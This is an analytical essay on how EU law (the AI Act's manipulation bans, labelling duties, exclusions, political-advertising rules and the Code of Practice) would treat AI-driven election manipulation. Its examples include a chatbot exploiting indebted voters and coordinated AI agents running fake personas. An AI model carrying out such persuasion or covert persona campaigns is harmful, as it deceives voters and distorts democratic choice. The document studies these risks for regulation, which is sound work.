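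Suppose a party's chatbot asks people about their finances, picks out those who cannot pay their debts and tells them that only its candidate will keep the bailiffs away. Every message carries the party's name, but disclosure does not exempt the chatbot from point (b), and the Commission expressly mentions over-indebtedness. However, point (b) would probably not protect a well-paid homeowner who is nervous about interest rates, because being worried about debt is not the same as being over-indebted.

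The party's liability would then depend on what the chatbot led people to do. If someone donated the rent money, or stopped repaying a loan because the chatbot promised that the candidate would cancel it, the financial harm would be easy to identify. If people only voted for the candidate, it would be hard to say what each of them lost. The chatbot might also make some people seriously anxious, which could count as psychological harm, but a regulator would have to distinguish that from the anxiety their debts already caused.

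The covert network's technique is the most clearly deceptive. The European Commission gives impersonation as an example of a system with a deceptive objective, but its example involves pretending to be another person, so a regulator might need a further argument to cover invented neighbours. The harm would be obvious if the personas spread a rumour that led a crowd to attack migrants. If they kept people from voting by spreading true stories about long queues, those people would lose something important, but the loss would not fit neatly under any of the four main types of harm.

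### When the victim is an electorate

Suppose a million people vote and one candidate wins by 10,000 votes. A voter who switches sides takes one vote from the winner and adds one to the loser, so a campaign that changed 5,001 votes would reverse the result:

2 × 5,001 = 10,002.

The country would get a different government, even though only about 0.5 percent of the voters would have changed their minds and each would have made a choice that many other people made for good reasons.

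It is unclear whether Article 5 covers harm to a society, such as a distorted election. Point (a) mentions harm to a "group of persons", and the Commission wants regulators to consider systemic and indirect effects, accepting that broader societal harms can compound individual ones. But it also says that the individual effects must always be "material and significant", and that regulators should interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are so high. A regulator would have a stronger case over one person injured after a rumour than over a distorted election that affected a million people.

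Causation is also hard to prove. The law requires only that harm be reasonably likely, so a regulator could cite Lin and colleagues, whose chatbots moved voters' preferences by several points, while the operators could cite Velez and colleagues, whose covert chatbot hardly changed anyone's opinion. Neither experiment shows what a particular network did in a particular election, and the effect of Slovakia's faked recording is uncertain because the same kind of evidence is missing.

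Records of what the operators told their AI system would be the best evidence of the technique and its objective. Operators who run an open-weight model can keep those records to themselves. The ban would still apply to them, because the Act's exemption for open-source systems does not cover banned practices, but there would be less evidence of a violation.

### Armies, intelligence services and researchers

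The AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exclusion depends on the purpose, not on who uses the system, so it can cover a private contractor as well as an army. If the fake accounts that Meta traced to people associated with the French military had used AI, the exclusion would probably have covered them. Like American law, the Act leaves foreign civilians with little protection from a democratic government's covert messages.

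The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. A company that sells persona software to both an army and political parties has to comply with the Act as a provider, though the army's military use remains exempt. The Act also covers police work and the activities of EU security agencies such as Europol. A health ministry countering vaccine rumours could not normally claim the exclusion, but an intelligence service sending the same messages to counter a foreign threat probably could.

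Under the case law the European Commission cites, national security concerns threats that could seriously destabilise a country, such as terrorism, so a government can't escape EU law just by calling its critics a security threat. But someone has to challenge the claim, which is difficult when the operation is secret. The text also doesn't specify which countries' defence counts. A Russian military unit that used fake personas against European voters might try to rely on the exclusion, though it seems unlikely to defend itself before a European regulator.

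A separate exclusion covers AI systems developed and used only for scientific research. The Commission says this permits studies of how people respond to subliminal or deceptive AI, subject to professional ethics and other laws. The ban should therefore not apply to a closed simulation such as IO Factory, at least while it remains a research tool. A related exclusion for product development does not cover tests in real-world conditions, so a company could not test a manipulative product on the public. The Commission also allows simulated phishing in security training, even when employees don't know about it. These provisions are more explicit about defensive research than the usage policies of Anthropic and OpenAI.

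### Labels and political advertising

Article 50 of the Act is easier to apply than Article 5 because it requires no proof of harm. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI. Providers of generative systems must also mark their output so that software can detect that it is AI-generated. The European Parliament and Council gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rule.

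Organisations that use AI have to label deepfakes and some AI-generated text on matters of public interest. They do not have to label text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility. This exception suits newspapers, but an outlet such as Sputnik could use it too. The Commission warns that even labelled deepfakes and chatbots can manipulate people and may sometimes fall under the ban in Article 5.

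GovAI's *Labeling of AI Agent Activity in Article 50 of the EU AI Act* points out that it is unclear whether the labelling duties cover AI agents that like and share posts without writing anything. People may mistake this activity for genuine public opinion. A covert operator would ignore the duties anyway, but if they clearly covered these actions, regulators could prove a violation without studying anyone's beliefs.

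Political advertising has its own EU regulation, which has applied in full since October 2025. Advertisers must disclose that a message is a political advertisement, whether they have targeted it, and how AI was involved in the targeting. Online, they may target people only with their explicit consent and only using personal data those people provided themselves. They may not profile people using especially sensitive data, such as religion or health, or target anyone at least a year below the voting age.

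Debt is not one of the specially protected kinds of data, so the party in the example could target indebted voters who had given it their financial details and explicitly agreed to this use. Most people would probably refuse if the request were honest. The regulation therefore makes the chatbot's strategy difficult without anyone having to decide whether appealing to debt worries is manipulative. Unlike OpenAI, the EU does not ban tailored campaign messages, but it gives recipients more control over the data used to tailor them.

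The AI Act also classifies systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk, which makes them subject to duties such as risk management and human oversight. Tools whose output voters never see, such as software for organising a campaign, are exempt. A tool that analyses audiences only for campaign staff would probably be exempt too, even though its analysis might determine what every voter later receives. The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, so they will not apply to many of the elections they could have helped protect.

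### Harmful manipulation in the Code of Practice

Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have separate obligations, and can show that they meet them by following a voluntary Code of Practice published in July 2025. For the most capable models, the Code lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that developers must assess. The other three are loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

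The Code's definition covers the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, aimed at large populations or powerful decision-makers. It suits elections better than Article 5 does, because it applies to the manipulation of a population and does not require an injured individual. OpenAI signed the Code, and so accepted this risk category, a few months after it removed persuasion from the risks tracked under its own framework.

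The Code does little about any particular campaign, however. Under it, developers should estimate what a model could do and reduce the risk, but they don't have to decide whether a customer is a fact-checker or a propagandist.

### Who enforces the bans

National authorities enforce Article 5 against most users of AI, and anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to them. EU countries had until August 2025, six months after the bans took effect, to designate these authorities. The Commission's AI Office supervises AI systems whose developer also built the underlying model, and AI built into the largest online platforms. If a covert network used ChatGPT, the AI Office would therefore be responsible for OpenAI, and a national authority would be responsible for the network.

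This division could be slow during an election. When a national authority asks the AI Office to act, the office has up to four months to agree or explain why it won't, according to the European Parliament and Council, and many campaigns would be over by then.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to investigate and fine developers of general-purpose models. An official said the AI Office intended to maintain a "constructive dialogue" with them, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*. The Commission's guidelines on manipulation use hypothetical systems as examples, so they are only a rough guide to how a regulator would treat a real influence operation, where records are incomplete and effects are disputed.

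### Mako's criticism and a reply

Some critics think these laws address the wrong problem. In *Why Europe’s Safeguards Against AI Disinformation Won’t Stop Russia’s Next Move*, Mako (2026) argues that Europe built its rules for AI that generates content on command. He expects Russia to use AI agents that pursue a goal, run fake personas, watch how people react and change tactics with little human help. According to Mako, a quarter of the foreign disinformation operations the EU's diplomatic service detected in 2025 involved AI tools, though that figure does not show how many used agents.

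His main objection is that the AI Act and the Digital Services Act focus on platforms' compliance and individual pieces of content, and miss coordination between agents. A thousand accounts might each post something mild and accurate but together create the false impression of a popular movement. The AI Act has no separate category for this. Gardhouse and Oueslati, in *The EU AI Act is not ready for agents*, find a similar weakness in the Code of Practice, which acknowledges risks that arise only when agents interact but gives developers no guidance on reducing them.

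Mako is right about the missing guidance, but Article 5 is less tied to single posts than he suggests. It bans the use of a system with a manipulative objective or effect, and the Commission accepts that a system may pursue that objective without being programmed to. The Act's definition of an AI system already includes autonomy. An operator who runs a thousand agents is responsible for using all of them, and regulators can consider their cumulative effect. The Digital Services Act also requires the largest platforms to assess intentional manipulation and automated exploitation of their services, and coordinated fake accounts fit that description fairly well.

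Even with a new legal category for coordinated agents, regulators would still face the harder problems of identifying an operator in Russia, obtaining evidence from private machines and, unless the new rule dropped the requirement, proving significant harm. A rule without a harm requirement would be easier to enforce, but it would need to target only concealed coordination. Otherwise, it could also apply to a charity that openly used several agents to answer questions about voting.

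Mako's practical proposals are more convincing than his case for a gap in the law. He wants the European Centre for Democratic Resilience, which coordinates warnings between EU countries, to have a permanent team that tests how AI agents could be used for foreign manipulation. The team could use simulations to test whether platforms detect a network whose individual posts look harmless, without deceiving the public.

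Mako also wants public money for AI that can quickly generate "counter-narratives". A European agency could publish these under its own name, or a security service could spread them under the names of invented citizens. Mako does not say that the counter-narratives must identify their source, and the AI Act would not require this of a security service that used its system exclusively for national security.
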